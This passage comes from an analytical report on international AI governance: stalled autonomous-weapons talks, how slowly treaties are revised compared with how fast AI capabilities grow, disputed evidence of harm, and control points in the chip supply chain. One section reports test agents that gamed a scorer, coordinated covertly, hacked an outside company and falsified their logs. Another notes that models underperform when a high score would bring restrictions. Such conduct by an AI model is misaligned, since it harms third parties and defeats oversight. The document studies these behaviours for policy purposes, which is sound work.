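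The experts nevertheless adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described it to a preparatory meeting the following week. The session is recorded in a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirms that the law of war applies, and requires enough control and human judgment to comply with that law. It also covers ways to reduce risk and hold people accountable. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

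States could agree on these elements without agreeing to be bound by them. At the same meeting, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and spoke of the weapons' "big advantages". India said rules should not impede legitimate research. The United States praised the report and asked for several more years of technical work.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* reports that it would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others, and Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* reports that the seven countries wanted it within a year. The same month, 163 states in the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports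 that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it and that nine states, including China, abstained. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had voted against an earlier resolution in December 2024. That resolution set up a meeting in New York, so comparing the two votes does not reliably show how opinion changed.

The CCW review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled before noon. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, so the conference could not adopt an agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Diplomats spent the rest of the week in informal sessions to get around Russia's veto. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites diplomats who named the United Kingdom,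 South Korea, Japan and Turkey as resisting binding rules alongside the three best-known opponents.

On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028. The conference president said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Experts will draft the text by consensus and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted binding rules within a year, called it a missed opportunity.

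The parties now have a drafting task and a date, but they have banned nothing, and their existing work suffered. Nakamitsu said that procedural disputes had prevented the conference from reviewing how states were implementing the convention. This is some evidence that a new issue can weaken the treaty it is attached to if it takes up much of the parties' time and effort.

### Why the same treaty could ban blinding lasers

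The consensus rule alone does not explain this result, because in 1995 the parties to the same convention agreed under that rule on a binding protocol against blinding lasers. Business Standard's *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that supporters of new rules cite the protocol as a precedent.

The 1995 protocol required armies to give up very little. It bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not cover blinding as a side effect of legitimate military uses, including attacks on optical equipment, so armies could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomous weapons could keep soldiers out of danger and make decisions faster than people can, and several parties are building or testing them.

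Landmines are another useful comparison because many armies relied on them. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots' as fears over AI* (2026) recounts how states frustrated with slow talks on a mine ban left the UN process and wrote the Ottawa Convention. The United States never ratified it but eventually stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpile. A treaty can therefore influence a major power that refuses to join, though this one took years.

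Supporters of autonomous-weapons rules could also have bypassed the veto on opening talks, because Article 8 of the CCW lets a majority of parties convene a negotiating conference. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts that majority at 65. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, though this did not commit them to using Article 8. Supporters instead accepted the weaker consensus text because they feared leaving Geneva with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. Such a conference could have written rules over the opposition of Russia and the United States, but could not have made either country accept them.

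Certain states probably objected because of the weapons' military value, and under the consensus rule a few objections were enough. The comparison does not show how much each factor contributed, because relations between Washington and Moscow were far better in 1995 and a laser designed to blind is easier to define than an autonomous weapon. Campaigners also suggested that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

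### Restraint when both sides could lose

The Geneva talks are a poor guide to frontier AI as a whole. An autonomous weapon may need only a small model that can recognise a tank. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told KPBS that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some of these weapons. The weapons also harm mainly the people they target, so L may be close to zero for the state that uses them. But if an AI system escaped human control or started a nuclear war by mistake, the state that built it could suffer as much as its rival.

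Where harm is shared in this way, states may accept restraint even on a technology they value, if the restraint is narrow. Suppose two states consider giving up one dangerous use of AI that is worth 1 to each, and a state that continues alone gains an advantage of 0.5. Stopping together is now worthwhile once L exceeds 0.5, and stopping alone is worthwhile once L exceeds 1.5. If L is 2 for that use, each state will give it up without a treaty, even while both keep competing on all other uses.

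A possible example also came from the week of the Geneva talks, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". The two governments had already been working on a channel for notifying each other of AI threats.

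Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why it was possible. Both militaries can still use AI to find targets, plan operations and guide drones. Each gives up only the option of letting a machine launch a major operation, and gains some protection against a war that neither leader chose. The understanding also had a precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that statement.

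The 2026 understanding is weaker evidence than the 2024 statement. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it, so its terms are known only from what officials have said. Neither "major" nor "involved" has a public definition. A person who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds is involved, and Liao warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. The understanding may also change nothing if neither leader had planned to hand such decisions to a machine.

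According to the Guardian report, American delegates in Geneva said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but the delegates remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. Russia told the September meeting that human control was important but insisted that each state should decide what form it takes. All three governments accept the principle of human control, but the United States and Russia resist an outside rule defining what it requires of them.

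### The score

As of late November 2026, frontier AI as a whole does not meet the condition that countries can accept what they would lose by holding back. The American government expects to lose trillions of dollars and a military lead through restraint, the Chinese military wants the same speed that American forces want, and neither has a substitute for frontier AI. A few narrow uses, such as letting an AI system launch a major attack, partly meet the condition, because the leaders of both countries appear willing to give them up but have published no terms.

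A disaster that hurt the leading states would change the score most, because it would raise their estimates of shared harm. Liao expects deadly errors to continue until a catastrophic one forces governments to reconsider. Reliable inspection would be a less harmful way to change the score. It would reduce each state's fear of being the only one to stop, although states would still give up the same benefits by stopping. They would give up less if companies could earn most of AI's commercial value from models they had already trained.

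The narrower uses would deserve a better score if the United States and China signed a text defining "major military actions", or if the United States or Russia decided to accept a binding protocol when the CCW experts report in 2028. If either country lets an AI system launch a major attack before then, even the narrow condition will no longer be met.

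## Pace of change against the pace of treaty revision

Even if governments accept restraint, their rule has to fit the technology that exists when it takes effect. The experts drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons have until 2028, and the most capable models of that year will probably differ a great deal from today's. Attaching AI to a treaty involves three separate delays: negotiating the attachment, waiting for it to enter into force, and later updating its technical content. Under the same host treaty, one of these steps can be quick and another extremely slow.

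### How long treaties take

The time spent negotiating is the hardest delay to predict because it depends on who objects. The HFC talks took seven years, and governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a binding rule. Both efforts had powerful opponents, and a rule on frontier AI probably would too.

The Kigali Amendment took effect 26 months after the parties agreed on it because they had set a later starting date. The 20th ratification arrived more than a year before that date, according to the Ozone Secretariat, so slow ratification did not cause the delay. The parties adopted the earlier Beijing Amendment in December 1999, and it took effect almost 27 months later, on 25 February 2002, according to ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. In arms control, the Chemical Weapons Convention dates from 1993 but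 took effect only in April 1997, as Kelle (2022) notes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. That was a new treaty, so an amendment might have been quicker.

Some treaty amendments never take effect. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. None received enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*, and in 1974 governments wrote a new convention that incorporated them all.

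### How fast frontier AI is changing

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this "time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, a 61-fold increase in 29 months. It put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months over the whole period since 2019.

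METR corrected its method in March, which reduced recent values by up to 20 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months on a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires an 80 per cent success rate. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, gives a doubling time of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

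In May, METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A treaty that had used METR's January test to define a dangerous model would have needed a new definition within four months.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. These points do not convert into doublings, but both measures show faster progress from about 2024.

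Suppose governments give negotiators a two-year mandate, and METR's time horizon doubles every four months. The time horizon would double six times during the mandate, growing by a factor of 64. If the best model could complete 16-hour tasks at the start, the best model at the end could complete 1,024-hour tasks, equivalent to about six months of full-time work.

These figures are calculations from assumed doubling times, not forecasts. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time gives growth by a factor of about 11, and an 89-day doubling time gives a factor of nearly 300. A four-month doubling time sustained over the seven years of the HFC talks would give a factor of two million, which is implausible. Still, even the slowest of these rates is far above that of HFCs, whose use was growing by less than a third every two years.

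A rule can stay current even as models improve. A ban on letting an AI system launch a major attack would mean the same thing however capable the system became. Rules that identify dangerous models by a number are more likely to go out of date. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that most proposals for international AI agreements contain such a number. These proposals would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

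The proposed limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. They would need regular revision, partly because better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest a meeting at least once a year to review the limit, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for revisions as often as every couple of months.

### Procedures for faster updates

Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol do not need ratification. In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties agreed on both an amendment and a set of adjustments, and the adjustments took effect first, in 1993, according to a timeline by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Adjustments adopted on 9 November 2018 took effect on 21 June 2019, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). They dealt with small exemptions for HCFCs, including medical sprays for burns and solvents for making rocket engines.

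Those seven months do not include preparation. Under Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol, the parties must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it, so the full process takes more than a year. One country cannot block an adjustment, because the parties can decide by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) responded to its failures of the 1960s by adopting tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect unless enough governments object. Under the 1974 SOLAS convention, most technical amendments take effect after two years, or after as little as one if the responsible committee shortens the period. Such an amendment is blocked only if more than a third of the member governments object, or if the objecting governments' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. IMO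 reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a slow procedure for amending its main text and a faster one for changing its schedules, the lists of chemicals on which its declarations and inspections rely. An amendment to the main text needs votes in favour from a majority of all parties and no votes against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. A change to the schedules needs no ratification.

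In March 2018, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Governments had never changed the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules until then, but that October Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding families of these agents. The table lists the steps in the convention's *Article XV* alongside the dates given by Kelle and by *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), from the OPCW, the organisation that implements the convention.

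| Step | Time limit | Novichok proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A party sends the proposal to the OPCW's Director-General | none | 16 October 2018 |
| The Director-General evaluates its consequences | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 |
| The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, makes a recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019, in favour |
| Any party may object | 90 days from receiving the recommendation | Russia objected on 9 April 2019 |
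| After an objection, the conference of all parties decides | next session | 27 November 2019, approved |
| The Director-General notifies governments | none | 10 December 2019 |
| The change takes effect for every party | normally 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 |

The whole process took 600 days. Without the objection, it would have taken about a year: 90 days for the recommendation, 90 days for possible objections and 180 days' notice. If METR's measure doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year and about thirtyfold in 600 days.

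The Executive Council rejected Russia's own proposal in February 2019. Burundi objected, so the conference had to consider both proposals. Russia revised its version, and the parties approved the two together by consensus. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* links Russia's change of position to the acceptance of its alternative. A procedure designed for technical updates therefore ended in a political trade, but it still produced a binding result much faster than the Kigali talks did.

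National law can add further delay. The Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the change took effect for Canada, eight months after the OPCW's date, even though Canada had co-sponsored the change. The OPCW had told governments that they would need to review their own legislation.

A fast procedure also does nothing until someone starts it. The OPCW's scientific advisers had considered reports of Novichok agents in 2011 but had no information they could verify, and a formal proposal came only after a poisoning.

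A proposed AI treaty would go further than any of these procedures. The draft is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superhuman AI. Article XIV would let a technical secretariat change definitions and methods with the approval of a majority of an executive council. These changes would need no ratification or fixed waiting period, so they could in principle take days. Every party would still have to accept a change to an article's purpose.

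### Whether delegation solves the problem

With these procedures, the pace of AI may not matter much, because governments could agree on a purpose once and let specialists set the numbers. This would work well if the right limit on training compute fell from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP, since a technical body could change the figure without changing the rest of the treaty.

Having a technical body update the limit would work less well if training compute stopped being the right thing to limit. Suppose a treaty covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company trains one with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then lets it work 100 times longer on each problem. Even if the extra work makes the model as dangerous as one above the limit, the treaty would not cover it. The technical body could lower the limit to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the company could then train its next model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and let it work longer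 still. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers already disagree about whether a limit should include the compute used to refine a model after its main training and to run it.

The same difficulty arose with HFCs under the ozone treaties. The parties could tighten limits on CFCs and HCFCs by adjustment, but they needed an amendment to add HFCs, which had replaced those gases.

This limitation comes partly from how a treaty is drafted. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its parties add new chemicals through the quick procedure because its purpose covers toxic chemicals in general. An AI treaty could likewise aim to control dangerous capabilities and let a technical body decide whether to measure training compute, the compute used to run a model, or something else. The draft by Yudkowsky and Soares might allow a change of measure, depending on whether the parties regarded it as a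 new definition or a new purpose.

Even under a broad mandate, lists can become outdated and inspectors may have to change what they monitor. In August 2020, two months after the Novichok entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not on any of the convention's schedules. Kelle reports that its structure combined features of several chemicals the parties had just added. Using it as a weapon was still illegal, because the convention also bans toxic chemicals based on their purpose, but the list inspectors rely on was already incomplete. AI inspectors would have a harder adjustment, since a new definition could require them to monitor how companies run their models after years of checking how they train them.

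The other problem is consent, because a council that can redefine what a treaty covers by majority vote can impose burdens on governments that voted against the change. States that would not accept the word "negotiate" for autonomous weapons are unlikely to grant that power over frontier AI. Delegation can therefore speed up later updates but prolong the original negotiation or cause it to fail.

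### The score for pace

As of late November 2026, frontier AI as a whole does not meet the condition that a host treaty can revise its rules as fast as the problem changes. The fastest existing procedures take about a year from proposal to effect, too slow for limits that may need revision every few months, and none lets a technical body change what an AI rule measures. A narrower rule, such as a ban on a particular use of AI, partly meets the condition because it depends less on how capable models are, though governments would still have to negotiate it and bring it into force.

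The score would improve if a treaty including the United States and China let a technical body replace an outdated measure within a few months, without any single state having a veto. It would also improve if progress slowed enough for a yearly review to keep up. A return to METR's older seven-month doubling time would still be too fast, because METR's measure would more than triple between reviews.

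## Disputed evidence of harm

A yearly review of AI rules would achieve little if governments could not agree on what the evidence showed. Arguments about that evidence often mix up four claims: that AI systems have a dangerous capability, that they have caused incidents, that these could lead to large-scale harm, and that such harm is probable. For CFCs, the corresponding claims were that chlorine can destroy ozone, that the ozone layer was thinning, that CFCs were responsible, and that many people would get skin cancer as a result. A government can accept the first two claims about AI and still doubt the others.

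### Capabilities and incidents

The evidence of capability is strongest for cyberattacks. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a frontier model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and, after they began using advanced models, 423 in April 2026. These discoveries helped defenders, but attackers could use the same capability. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that criminals and state-associated groups were already using AI in their operations, but the researchers could not tell whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

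The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, which falls far short of showing that they would. The one randomised laboratory trial of AI help in biology used models from mid-2025.

Capability tests can err in either direction. Bengio and colleagues warn that good test results often overstate how useful a model is, because real work is messier than a test. But some models can detect when they are being tested, and in some experiments models scored lower after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. A low score on a test of dangerous skills therefore may not mean that the model lacks them.

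Researchers have documented AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and hacking, but have little systematic data on how common or severe most of these crimes are. Before July 2026, nearly all the evidence on loss of control came from laboratories.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Two were from METR, which produces the time-horizon measurements, and one was from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the fullest independent account.

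OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone and break into a target program through a particular flaw, but some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

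The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. The investigators found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.

Activity declined after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI published that report on the same day as the independent one came out, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

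The attack showed that agents can cooperate against their developer's wishes and harm an outside company, which had been disputed. In February, Bengio and colleagues had recorded one reason for optimism, that some experts expected monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour before it did damage. The attack weakens that reason, because OpenAI did not identify its agents' role until more than a week after the attack began.

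The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The agents were trying to get a better test score, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they sought lasting power or tried to hurt people. They also badly misunderstood their situation, spending days trying to defeat a check on their transcripts that OpenAI had apparently never built. Most agents were not involved. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent of them joined the message board. This is somewhat reassuring, but a company that runs that many agents can have a serious problem even when most of them behave well.

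Experts disagree about what went wrong. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a panel of UN scientists says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. The panel is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar attacks. If they are right, the causal path to a larger disaster is more plausible than it would be after an ordinary security lapse.

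Whether the attack counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. The UN panel uses the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, which describes part of what happened in July. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, and the July attack does not meet that definition. Two delegations could therefore read the same reports and disagree about whether a loss of control has already occurred.

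The investigation has limits too. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without an explicit note. The volume of material forced them to rely heavily on what they call "often-unreliable" AI agents for analysis. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their wording. They did not try to verify OpenAI's own report.

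### What experts agree on, and how far apart they are

The International AI Safety Report is the broadest attempt to record where experts agree. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led more than 100 contributing experts, and over 30 governments and international organisations nominated advisers. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States, although many of the writers and reviewers work at American universities.

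Its contributors agreed that the systems of late 2025 could not cause a loss of control as they strictly defined it. Agents still failed at long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers and stay running. The contributors also agreed that the relevant skills were improving. They reasoned that to escape control, a system would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Bengio says that all three were present in the Hugging Face attack, but a severe loss of control would require much stronger capabilities than the agents showed.

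The contributors disagreed about how likely such an outcome is. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that people will stop it in time. The report attributes this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them, so more data on present systems would not settle it quickly.

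Forecasts show how wide the split is. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, depending on the wording of the question. Both exercises predate the current generation of models, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part.

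A gap this large could determine whether a treaty makes sense. In the earlier example of two rival states, stopping together was worthwhile once the expected loss from one programme (L) exceeded 5, and stopping alone once it exceeded 15. Suppose each state would lose 1,000 in a disaster. If a programme adds 0.38 percentage points to the probability of disaster, L is 3.8 and neither state should want a treaty. If it adds 3 points, L is 30 and each state should stop whatever the other does. The forecasts cover all AI development up to 2100, so they do not measure the risk from one programme, but they show how two governments could both consult serious people and adopt opposite policies.

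Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that insurers can estimate the risk of a fire from past fires, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. They add that there is no theory of AI from which to calculate the odds, as astronomers calculate the path of an asteroid. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and they see no good reason for governments to impose costly rules on that basis.

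*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) disputes the causal path to harm. It argues that people will not hand important decisions to an AI system until it has proved reliable in less important work. It also predicts that ordinary precautions, such as audits and strict limits on what a system can access, will keep AI under human control, as similar measures do for other technologies.

The Hugging Face attack weakens part of this position. A policy of extending trust gradually would not have protected Hugging Face, because nobody had decided to trust the agents with another company's systems. But the agents depended on weak isolation, which is the kind of fault that ordinary precautions address. The objection to the forecasts is unaffected, because one attack with limited damage is little evidence of how often catastrophes will happen. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety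 Report and Kapoor was one of its writers, so its account of the disagreement did not come only from people who fear the worst.

### What governments knew about ozone

Governments acted on CFCs while much of the science was still in dispute. They adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published their discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica. In the Convention, governments promised research and cooperation but set no limits on any chemical. When they signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, they knew about the ozone hole but not its cause, which NASA was still investigating by flying aircraft into the hole from southern Chile.

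| Kind of evidence | Vienna Convention, March 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | After the attribution studies, March 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Laboratory work showed that chlorine destroys ozone | Unchanged | Aircraft had found the same chemistry at work over Antarctica |
| Incidents | No agreed loss of ozone | A hole over Antarctica | Losses over populated northern latitudes as well |
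| Causal path | Plausible in models | Chlorine, air currents and the solar cycle were rival explanations for the hole | Chlorine from CFCs and related chemicals was the main cause of the hole |
| Size of future harm | Estimates had fallen sharply | Disputed | Still uncertain, but losses were larger than models had predicted |

In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16 per cent, but in 1984 it cut that estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. A government that wanted to wait could easily have cited the change as a reason.

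Governments did have a chemical mechanism that most scientists accepted. They could also measure production in tonnes and weight each gas by how much ozone it destroys. In 1986 the World Meteorological Organization, NASA and other agencies published a joint assessment by about 150 scientists from several countries. Governments trusted it, and it was their delegations' common starting point.

Countries did not need to agree on the cause of the ozone hole to adopt a first treaty, but agreement seems to have affected how strict the rules became. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988 an international panel reported that CFCs were mainly responsible for the hole, and within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making them. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production in developed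 countries by 2000. Better substitutes also contributed to the stricter rules.

Historians disagree about how much the unexplained hole influenced the negotiators. Benedick, the chief American delegate, played down its part in the talks. Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole made precautionary action much easier to accept. If she is right, a dramatic incident can prompt governments to act before anyone understands it, and the Hugging Face attack might prompt them to act on AI.

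Even with a countable quantity and a trusted assessment, the evidence of harm would be less persuasive for AI than it was for CFCs. Twice as many tonnes of CFC-11 put roughly twice as much chlorine into the atmosphere, but nobody can say how much more harm to expect from twice as much training compute or a higher test score. A government that expects to lose trillions of dollars and a military advantage by restraining AI will also want a better estimate of the danger than the United States needed for CFCs.

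### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in August 2025. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, including two each from the United States, China and Germany and one from Russia. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports that they serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. Their task is to record scientific agreement and disagreement without prescribing policy. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

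The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and a short brief on the Hugging Face attack on 21 September. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes Ressa as saying that the panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, though members need not endorse every point. Members nevertheless agreed that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems do not exist. Governments can conclude from this that scientists cannot exclude serious harm, but not how probable that harm is, and a sceptical finance ministry will ask for more.

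The UN panel's preliminary report repeats some of the conclusions of the International AI Safety Report, but the teams behind them overlap. Bengio leads one and helps to lead the other, and at least two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the earlier report. The reports' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

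In some ways the panel is well placed to do what the ozone panels did. It is a standing body with members from the countries that matter most, and it published its brief on the July attack within about ten weeks. The ozone treaty requires a scientific assessment only every four years.

The ozone panels work for a treaty. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to review their controls in light of the panels' findings, so new results go to people who can change the rules. Other experts advise the parties on which substitutes work and what they cost. The AI panel reports to governments in general, and its preliminary report covers topics from frontier models to school tutoring and crop forecasts. A host treaty could name the panel as its adviser, but it would probably also need a smaller group that worked only on frontier AI.

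Lack of access would be harder to fix. NASA didn't need a chemical company's permission to fly into the Antarctic ozone hole, but scientists usually need a developer's permission to study its frontier model. The panel complains that companies largely design the tests of their own products, and that government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. OpenAI gave outsiders access after the July attack, but it could have refused.

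Governments would also have to trust the panel. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges close links between the panel and donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. Such links would give governments an excuse to ignore findings they disliked, even though the links would not show that the findings were wrong. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" suggests that the United States may be quick to ignore such findings.

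### The score for evidence

As of late November 2026, frontier AI partly meets the condition that governments agree on evidence of harm. There is strong evidence that frontier AI has dangerous cyberattack capabilities, and the Hugging Face attack is well documented. Experts still disagree about whether such incidents could lead to a catastrophe and how likely one is. Governments reached a first ozone agreement despite similar gaps in the evidence, but the mechanism of harm was better understood and they had much less to lose by acting.

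Independent investigation would improve the score most. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators need to be able to run the models involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. If it did, developers might be able to prevent such attacks cheaply, and sceptics would have a stronger case against a treaty. If the behaviour persisted through every change in training, governments would have evidence of a general cause, much as the flights over Antarctica gave them evidence of what caused the ozone hole.

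## Concentrated hardware and spreading algorithms

Governments that agree on a danger still need something to count, as they count tonnes of gas under the Montreal Protocol. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent is the hardware that companies use to train and run models. Developers also need algorithms, the methods by which a model learns from data, and training produces weights, the billions of numbers that make up the finished model. Hardware is difficult to make and fairly easy to detect, but anyone who has the algorithms or weights can copy them for almost nothing.

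### From lithography machine to data centre

An advanced chip starts in a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Chip factories use these machines to make processors that other companies, such as Nvidia, design. Separate production lines make high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor and supplies it with data. The finished product is called an AI accelerator. Cloud companies install accelerators by the thousand in data centres, and AI developers rent many of them.

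*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of hardware as a target for regulation, found that a few companies dominate several of these stages. The table combines its figures for lithography and fabrication with newer estimates for accelerators from Voronoi's *Ranked* and for ownership from Epoch AI. The newer estimates measure computing power in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator.

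| Stage | Main companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Fabrication of advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung | About 90% and 10% of contract production (2020) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all, between them |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | 66%, 22%, 5%, 5% and 3% of computing power shipped by these five (late 2025) |
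| Ownership of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71%, between them (late 2025) |

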